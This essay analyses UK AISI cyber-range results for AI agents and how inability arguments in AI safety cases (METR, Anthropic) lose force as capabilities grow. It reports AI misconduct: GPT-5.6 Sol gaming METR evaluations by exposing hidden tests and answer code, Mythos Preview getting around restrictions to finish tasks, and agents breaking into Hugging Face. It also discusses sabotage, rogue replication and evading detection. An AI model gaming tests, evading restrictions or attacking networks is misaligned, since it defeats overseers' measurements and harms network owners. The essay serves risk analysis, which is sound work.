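The hacking exercises that UK AISI uses to study budgets and repeated runs are short, while a real attack on a company combines many such tasks across several machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must break through. Within a few months in 2026, agents went from never finishing one of these attacks to finishing it regularly. On the hardest range, one model failed every attempt, and its successor solved the range in every run it completed.

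### The Last Ones

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over fully. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It can repeat a failed step until it reaches the limit of 100 million tokens, whereas on a monitored network a mistake can end the attempt.

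Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In ten runs it completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

With only ten runs per model, the differences in finished runs could be due to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs and the April version finished three. If the two were equally good, the newer one would have at least six of those nine about 18 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none. If it were as good as the April version, all three finished runs would belong to the April version about 10 percent of the time. The step counts are better evidence of a difference because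 they use every run, not only the few that finished.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April Mythos Preview could not complete it. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. In May the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was not proof that industrial systems were out of reach, and the protection it gave lasted about a month. The newer version had the same name as the old one, and AISI points out that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new release.

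### More tokens for the older models

If the older models had got stuck because they lacked some ability, extra tokens should eventually have stopped helping them. UK AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no such plateau. Performance grew log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress. The April evaluation covered nine models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview and including Sonnet 4.5, and also found that they kept making progress across the budgets UK AISI tried, although the two oldest models were given at most 10 million tokens.

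An agent's average progress can rise with more tokens even if it lacks an ability it needs to complete the attack, because more runs may reach the same difficult step without any of them getting past it.

Progress of this kind also becomes expensive. Suppose an agent completes 16 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds six more steps. Completing all 32 would take $10^{16/6}$, or about 460, times as many tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a single run would cost about $93,000. A criminal group might pay that to attack one valuable victim, but it would probably do better to wait for the next model.

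### Bad luck or a missing ability

Opus 4.6's ten failures could have been bad luck. A rough calculation, which is not one of UK AISI's own, gives an idea of how likely that is. Suppose that a run ends at its first slip and that each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same chance $s$. The average number of steps completed is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{32}s^j=\frac{s\,(1-s^{32})}{1-s}.$$

An average of 16 steps implies that $s$ is about 95.3 percent. About 22 percent of runs should then get through all 32 steps, and ten runs without a finish would occur about 9 percent of the time. The same calculation for the April version of Mythos Preview also predicts more finished runs than UK AISI saw:

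| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Expected finishes in ten runs | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

Together the two models should have finished about seven of their 20 runs, but they finished three. A total that low would occur about 5 percent of the time. This suggests, but does not prove, that some steps were much harder than others for these models. It does not show that any step was impossible for Opus 4.6.

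Neither assumption is realistic. The steps differ in difficulty, and if the later ones are harder, fewer runs finish even though the agent has some chance at each step. The agent can also try again after a mistake, so the run doesn't end there. Random mistakes should therefore mostly use up tokens, and an agent that still stops halfway has probably either run out of tokens or reached a step it can almost never do.

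Knowing where each run stopped would be more informative than knowing the average. If every step were equally hard, about a third of Opus 4.6's runs would have failed within the first eight steps, whereas most runs would have stopped at about the same place if the model lacked one necessary ability.

Whether Opus 4.6 fails by chance or always gets stuck at the same step makes a large difference to a misuser. If it had a 22 percent chance of finishing, ten runs would produce at least one complete takeover about 91 percent of the time. If it could never get past one particular step, no number of runs would be enough unless an expert did that step. Ten failures are compatible with both cases, because by the formula for runs without a success, a success rate of up to 26 percent per run remains plausible.

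### Zero Energy

Opus 4.6 got halfway through a weakly defended network that contained a deliberate way in. UK AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

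On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had already solved Zero Energy. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* is the most detailed press account of the technical report. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have their own Windows directory service, which controls accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The agent starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and no login credentials for the network. It has to recover the stored, scrambled password (the hash) of the main administrator account in the research domain, which would give it control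 of the Windows systems there.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

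UK AISI says the two models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. That suggests the newer models could do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, and did not just make fewer mistakes. But the earlier ranges had a planted way in, so they may never have required an agent to work this way.

### Real networks and the NCSC's reading

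UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe OpenAI's public products. Automatic endpoint protection, software that guards individual machines, was running on the range, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well with how UK AISI had built the simulation. The machines had only security updates released before September 2026.

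An error in the set-up of the range's router also helped the agents. It let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes UK AISI's conclusion that the models unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. The institute plans to correct the error and test agents from both outside and inside the network.

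The error may explain part of the Astra models' perfect record, because an agent that has to get through the outer machines first has more chances to fail. It explains the difference between the models less well, because if GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range with the same router, it had the same help and still failed.

The goal was also narrow, since a criminal who has an administrator's password hash still has to find valuable data and steal or encrypt it before anyone intervenes. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. This could make the test harder than a real attack in some ways, because careless users and forgotten systems often give intruders a way in. UK AISI ran the test without internet access. It thinks the agents might do better with better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding them, but it did not test how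 useful the models would be to a human attacker.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation today. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he adds that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports his view that defenders could detect such attacks, which helps only if they react in time.

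Haigh's caution seems right. The test shows that the models can find a way through a hardened network, but not how often they would be caught, because no one was trying to catch them.

### A safety margin that disappeared in two months

Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Help Net Security does not say how many attempts the model had, but even two failures in two attempts would be strong evidence. If all three models were equally likely to solve the range and two of their 25 runs failed, both failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's only one time in 300. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate is above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence.

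GPT-5.6 Sol alone therefore fell short of what this network required, which left a real safety margin. Repeated attempts had not overcome that margin, even though an agent that nobody shuts out can also retry within each run. It is unknown how many more attempts would have failed. Even if twelve attempts all failed, a success rate of up to 22 percent would remain plausible, and a misuser could make far more than twelve attempts.

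The margin also applied only to networks about as secure as this one. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Those agents worked in large numbers with internet access, so the two cases are not directly comparable. Still, a model's complete failure against a well-defended simulated network is weak evidence of how it would do against the many organisations with weaker defences.

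OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the margin disappeared between models about two months apart. UK AISI had spent more than twice that long building the range. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the same post as the successes of that model's two successors, when both were already on the market, so nobody outside the institute could have relied on the margin while it lasted.

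The cost of a successful attack changed just as abruptly. UK AISI's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, so spending more on them would not have bought a success. With GPT-6.2 Astra every run succeeded, at a median cost of $168, which is therefore also roughly the cost per success. A misuser would need access to the model without its safeguards, which OpenAI does not offer the public. Haigh expects that barrier to weaken because, according to UK AISI, open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. He expects open models with similar hacking abilities during 2027.

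### Whether pass-or-fail scoring makes the jumps

Scoring a long attack only by whether the agent finishes can make steady progress look sudden. In the simple model of a 32-step attack that ends at the first slip, small gains at each step have large effects on the finishing rate:

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
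| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The second column shows that the first agent was already getting a quarter of the way. An evaluator who looks only at the last column could easily see no successes in ten runs with the first agent and several with the third, and conclude that a new ability had appeared.

The results on The Last Ones fit this explanation fairly well. Between Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview, the finishing rate rose from zero to 30 percent, while the average number of steps completed rose by only about a third, from 16 to 22. Opus 4.6's average step count was a warning sign even though its finishing rate was zero, because a model that gets halfway through an attack on average may be close to finishing one.

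The simulated attacks also show that an attempt can do harm even if it scores zero. An AI agent that has completed 16 of 32 steps may already have passwords or confidential files, and a person could take over from there.

But the difference between finishing an attack and not finishing it is real, however the attempts are scored. An extortionist who needs control of the whole network gains little from an agent that always stops at step 30 and a great deal from one that reaches step 32. For that extortionist, the jump in the last column is what matters, even if many small improvements caused it.

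Steady progress is a much weaker explanation for Zero Energy. The range has no planted route, so it lacks a fixed sequence of steps like those of The Last Ones, but the same reasoning gives a rough test. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol's true chance of solving it was 10 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 78 percent. If a run consists of many equally hard steps and fails at the first slip, the chance of a slip at each step must have fallen by a factor of about nine ($\ln 0.10/\ln 0.78$), regardless of the number of steps.

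That is far faster than the trend on UK AISI's shorter tasks. In February the institute estimated that the time horizon for 80 percent success on those tasks, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, was doubling every 4.7 months. If failures happen at a constant rate, cutting that rate to a ninth makes the horizon nine times as long, which would take a little over three doublings, or about 15 months. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra took about two months. The trend is an uncertain guide here, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten it by a wide margin and UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend. Even so, steady progress at the February pace, scored pass or fail, cannot explain the gap. Either progress had become much faster, or the range depended on a few abilities that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked and GPT-6 Astra had.

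Tests with many separate targets give a less dramatic picture of the same two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports success rates on attacks against real software and hardware, which it sorts by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore already a capable hacking model, though it lacked something Zero Energy required, and GPT-6 Astra still failed against some targets.

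Average success over many targets can rise smoothly even when success on each target appears suddenly. Suppose a new model always breaks into 39 of 100 networks, and its predecessor always broke into 17 of those 39 but never into any other network. The average has slightly more than doubled, but for the owners of the 22 newly vulnerable networks, the chance that an attack succeeds has gone from zero to 100%. A government tracking the general level of danger can use the average, but the owner of one network needs to know whether an agent can break into that network.

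Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every completed run of Zero Energy, but the newer model was almost three times as fast. Speed matters when defenders are watching. If they have a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an agent and shutting it out, an agent that needs 42.6 hours finishes unnoticed about 11 percent of the time, and one that needs 15.4 hours does so about 45 percent of the time.

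## Safety arguments that rest on what agents cannot yet do

Someone who knew only GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy could have argued that well-defended company networks were safe from it, because it had failed to break into one. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is acceptable because it lacks an ability that a particular harm requires. In 2024 AI companies mostly relied on such arguments, often without stating them explicitly.

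### The parts of an inability argument

Two papers on safety cases from that year described the argument in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already have them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) covered AI catastrophes in general, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) worked through the example of hacking.

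Goemans and colleagues start their argument by specifying a harm, including who would cause it, how, and against what target. In their example, a person with a technical background but no hacking expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model would have to raise that person's skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't attack a power station to find out whether the model can do this, so they use proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises, chosen so that a model that fails them could not enable the harm. They also set the pass mark low, so that better prompts or software after the test would not make a failing model dangerous.

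Clymer and colleagues want testers to train the model on the proxy tasks before concluding that it can't do them. Training can reveal an ability that retries would miss, because a model that fails a hundred times may only need examples of how to succeed. They also want the testers who look for dangerous uses to be about as resourceful as real attackers. They concede that this match is hard to show, since testers are unlikely to find the best software to build around a model.

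The two papers disagree about whether the threshold should be a number. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as showing that the chance of catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, for example 0.1 percent. By the formula for runs without a success, it takes about 3,000 failures in a row to show that even a single attempt has less than a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding. Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold in words, because they think that turning test results into a probability of disaster would suggest more precision than anyone has.

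Goemans and colleagues suggest saving work by testing the least demanding harmful scenarios, since a model that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones. This inference is risky when an agent's abilities are uneven, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, so testers can't assume that models gain abilities in order of difficulty.

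*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases would argue that models lacked dangerous abilities, and that this argument would fail when models eventually gained them. Companies would then have to show that their models would not use those abilities to cause harm, or that the restrictions in place would prevent them from doing so.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR made an inability argument about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the assessment as a big step forward in judging whether a new model, or its near successors, could cause a catastrophic loss of control.

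METR considered two main harms. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise speeds up progress so much that people can't handle the risks. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the money and computers it needs to run independently of people and resists being shut down. METR also assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage work inside an AI company.

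GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 and similar models were unlikely to make either of the main harms possible, even after further development, as long as the gain in ability was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later saw that this was close to circular, because it assumed a small gain in ability to predict a small risk. From then on it limited its predictions to a period of time instead of a gain in ability.

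METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, covered the next six months. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models and assumed the company might have had an equally good model 60 days before the release. Using a growth rate near the top of that range, it projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought other reasonable methods would mostly give horizons below 20 hours, which it still considered too short for either harm.

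Agents would have to do nearly all of the engineering to make researchers ten times as fast. If a person spends more than a tenth of the time the work used to take on checking and correcting an agent's code, the work can't go ten times faster, even if the agent writes the code instantly. METR expected checking to take at least that long in some areas. An agent trying to survive on its own would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

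METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than in tests. Agents that could complete hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and in a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI tools. But GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a real target can also be easier than a test.

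The conclusion depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said it had not suppressed the model's relevant abilities, knew of no evidence against METR's main results, and had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that the model did no security-critical work without some human oversight. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish under their agreement, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

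METR checked whether it had underestimated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation, but the model gained little beyond 5 million. Removing seven flawed tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also gave the model five attempts at each of two tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all ten. After five failures at a task, the model could still plausibly have up to a 45 percent chance of success per attempt, so these failures add little to the safety argument.

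METR also estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on every task as the best agent it had tested on that task. The estimate was about 10 hours, nearly four times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considers this much too high for a single agent, because the estimate uses the luckiest agent's result on each task. But someone who wants to cause harm, and who can try several models and recognise a success, would be closer to this hypothetical agent than to any one model.

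### How long a margin lasts

If a harm requires a horizon $H$, the current horizon is $h$, and horizons double every $D$ months, the margin lasts

$$D\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

months. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and on the new set GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes. Suppose for illustration that a harm requires 40 hours, or one working week. That is about 11 times as long, or 3.5 doublings.

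| Doubling time | Margin lasts | Starting from August 2025, it ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days, METR's long-run trend | 24 months | August 2027 |
| Four months, a more recent trend | 14 months | October 2026 |
| 89 days, METR's estimate since 2024 | 10 months | June 2026 |

Doubling the requirement to 80 hours would add only one doubling, or three to seven months. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes. That range spans 2.2 doublings, or about nine months at one doubling every four months.

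The models that followed fit the middle row best. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. Its reported horizon of about a working week would mean that horizons doubled about every 3.7 months. The horizon figure comes from a second-hand source, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

METR's six-month forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, seems to have held. In June 2026, two months after the forecast ended, METR's standard scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring, but it was outside the forecast. Scores on METR's new tasks are higher than on the old ones, by more than half in GPT-5's case, so the comparison with the forecast is rough.

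### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

The 11.3-hour figure was one of three results for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

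METR normally counts cheating as failure. If it instead discarded those attempts, it lost all its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The two last columns of this table are calculated from METR's horizons and GPT-5's 214 minutes:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 | Time left until 40 hours, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 6.4 months | 7 months |
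| Discarded | 71 hours | 2.5 months | None |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Under 1.7 months | None |

The 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

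Seven months earlier, counting cheating runs as successes had made much less difference. METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

Marking cheating as failure makes sense when measuring how much honest software work a model can do. But an agent that gets at hidden code in a test may be showing the ability it would need to get around restrictions elsewhere, so an inability argument about harms that depend on this ability should not treat the attempt as a failure.

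METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This inference was reasonable but weaker than one from a direct measurement, because a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

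METR also thought that, for models at that time, limited ability did more than good behaviour to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

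On 26 June 2026, METR published its assessment of whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research. The next day, OpenAI received the first alert about a group of agents, some running on that model, that later broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not contradict METR's assessment, because a model can lack the ability needed for one kind of harm and still be able to cause another.

### Unreliability in Anthropic's risk reports

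Anthropic has used its models' unreliability as part of a safety argument about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own inside an organisation that uses it. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The model made basic arithmetic errors, called functions that did not exist and tried to receive payments into accounts it had made up.

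Anthropic concluded that a long, secret plan would probably fail because the model would make a mistake somewhere. It also concluded that if the model tended to attempt such plans, some attempts would fail visibly enough for people to notice and add protections. The company considered this strong reassurance about harms that need long, reliable and secret work, but weaker reassurance about harms that need a single action. The harm it could least rule out was a deliberate leak of its own secrets, which it considered far removed from a catastrophe.

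Both conclusions weaken as models become more reliable. Suppose a model attempts a harmful plan ten times. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of going wrong in a way that people notice, they will notice at least one attempt 97 percent of the time. If better models reduce that chance to 3 percent, people will notice at least one only 26 percent of the time, and more of the attempts will succeed.

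Anthropic's descriptions of its models show how quickly this happened. In February 2026 Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeated the phrase for Mythos Preview, but with "hours or days". The company's overall rating of this risk changed more slowly:

| Date | Subject | Rating |
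|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as a whole | Low |

The July wording comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, and the change to "low" from rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its safety documentation for Opus 5, Anthropic had argued partly that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it already rated as very low risk, and that it showed no new worrying behaviour.

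Anthropic gave its reasons for the first increase in April. Mythos Preview was much more capable than any earlier model and worked more independently. Its skill at software and hacking also made it better at getting around restrictions, which it sometimes did to finish a task, as Opus 4.6 had. The gap between the two models was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to the absence of serious trouble from earlier models. It had also found errors in its training and security processes. It did not consider these errors a significant risk at that level of ability, but would in more capable models.

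An inability argument can also weaken when the tests become too easy. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so, according to METR, the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The conclusion may still have been correct, but Anthropic could no longer cite a test that the model had failed. By August, according to rud.is, the company was less confident about automated research too, and its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

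### Whom the margin holds against

A 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to what a misuser can do, because a misuser may need only one success. If GPT-5's chance of success falls at a constant rate with task length, it completes a 40-hour task about once in 2,400 attempts. Under the more flexible model that Ord came to prefer, with a typical $\kappa$ of 0.6, it does so about once in 19 attempts. Retries would help less than this on average, because GPT-5 fails many tasks on every attempt. Still, a misuser who can easily check results may be able to cause harm through a task much longer than the model's 50 percent horizon.

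The same horizon overstates what an agent can do if it must never be caught. Suppose any failure exposes the agent and it acts only if it has a 90 percent chance of success. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon could attempt only plans of up to about six hours. This is the best reason for Anthropic to count unreliability as a protection. But not every failure exposes an agent, and OpenAI's agents kept going after setting off an alert. An agent also needs very little reliability to do harm with a single command.

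A larger budget can use up much of the margin without any new model. A higher token limit raised UK AISI's estimated horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. That increase equals 2.8 doublings, or 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from a larger budget on METR's software tasks, so testers have to measure the effect of budget separately for each kind of harm.

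Companies also use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. A model two months ahead of the public one has a horizon about 1.4 times as long if horizons double every four months, and 1.6 times as long if they double every 89 days. METR's 60-day allowance doesn't cover a longer lead. Anthropic's August report, published on 14 August, described the situation up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. He also speculates that a model in Anthropic's report, known only as Model 2, may be too capable or dangerous to release.

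A thief who steals a model's weights gets rid of the company's safeguards and can keep the model indefinitely, train it further and combine it with better software as it appears. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that a safety case for an open-weight model has to look further ahead because the developer can't effectively take the model offline. A model that has escaped a company's control needs a safety margin that lasts as long as anyone might use it, rather than only until the next test, as with a model the company can switch off.

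### Margins with an expiry date

Both 2024 papers allow for the evidence going out of date. Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a "deployment window", after which regulators would have to reassess the system, as they do with licences in other industries. They also want auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. Goemans and colleagues want written procedures for revising the case when circumstances change and for taking the model offline quickly in an emergency. Anthropic says it expects to publish its risk reports every three to six months.

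An inability argument can therefore be sound even if the margin will disappear, as long as the next test comes first. The necessary size of the margin follows from the growth rate. If a company may have an equally capable model two months before release, the horizon that a harm requires must exceed the measured one by at least this factor:

| Doubling time | Retest after 3 months | Retest after 6 months | Retest after 12 months |
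|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 4 | 11 |
| 89 days | 3.3 | 6.7 | 28 |

METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed for fivefold growth over about six months, and its 20-hour ceiling allowed for 7.4-fold growth. Both margins are large enough if the doubling time is four months, and the ceiling is high enough even if it is 89 days. If tests were run only once a year, the margin would have to be so large that few inability arguments could meet it.

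The table assumes steady growth, but testing every six months could miss a jump like the one on Zero Energy, which happened between models released about two months apart. METR acknowledges that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. Companies should therefore also test each substantially better model before using it internally, regardless of the schedule.

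Putting an expiry date on a safety argument protects people only if the company is prepared to restrict the model when a retest shows that it can now do the tasks. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market, and that testers may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on.

Testers may lose the ability to show that a safety margin still exists before the model reaches the dangerous level. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a model reaches 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure reliably in May 2026, after 2.2 doublings. It reaches 40 hours, where the margin runs out, after 3.5 doublings, which is about five months later at four months per doubling. A company that wants to keep relying on the model's inability has to build longer tasks before the model passes the 16-hour limit, and in November 2025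 METR was already short of tasks that take people more than 20 hours.
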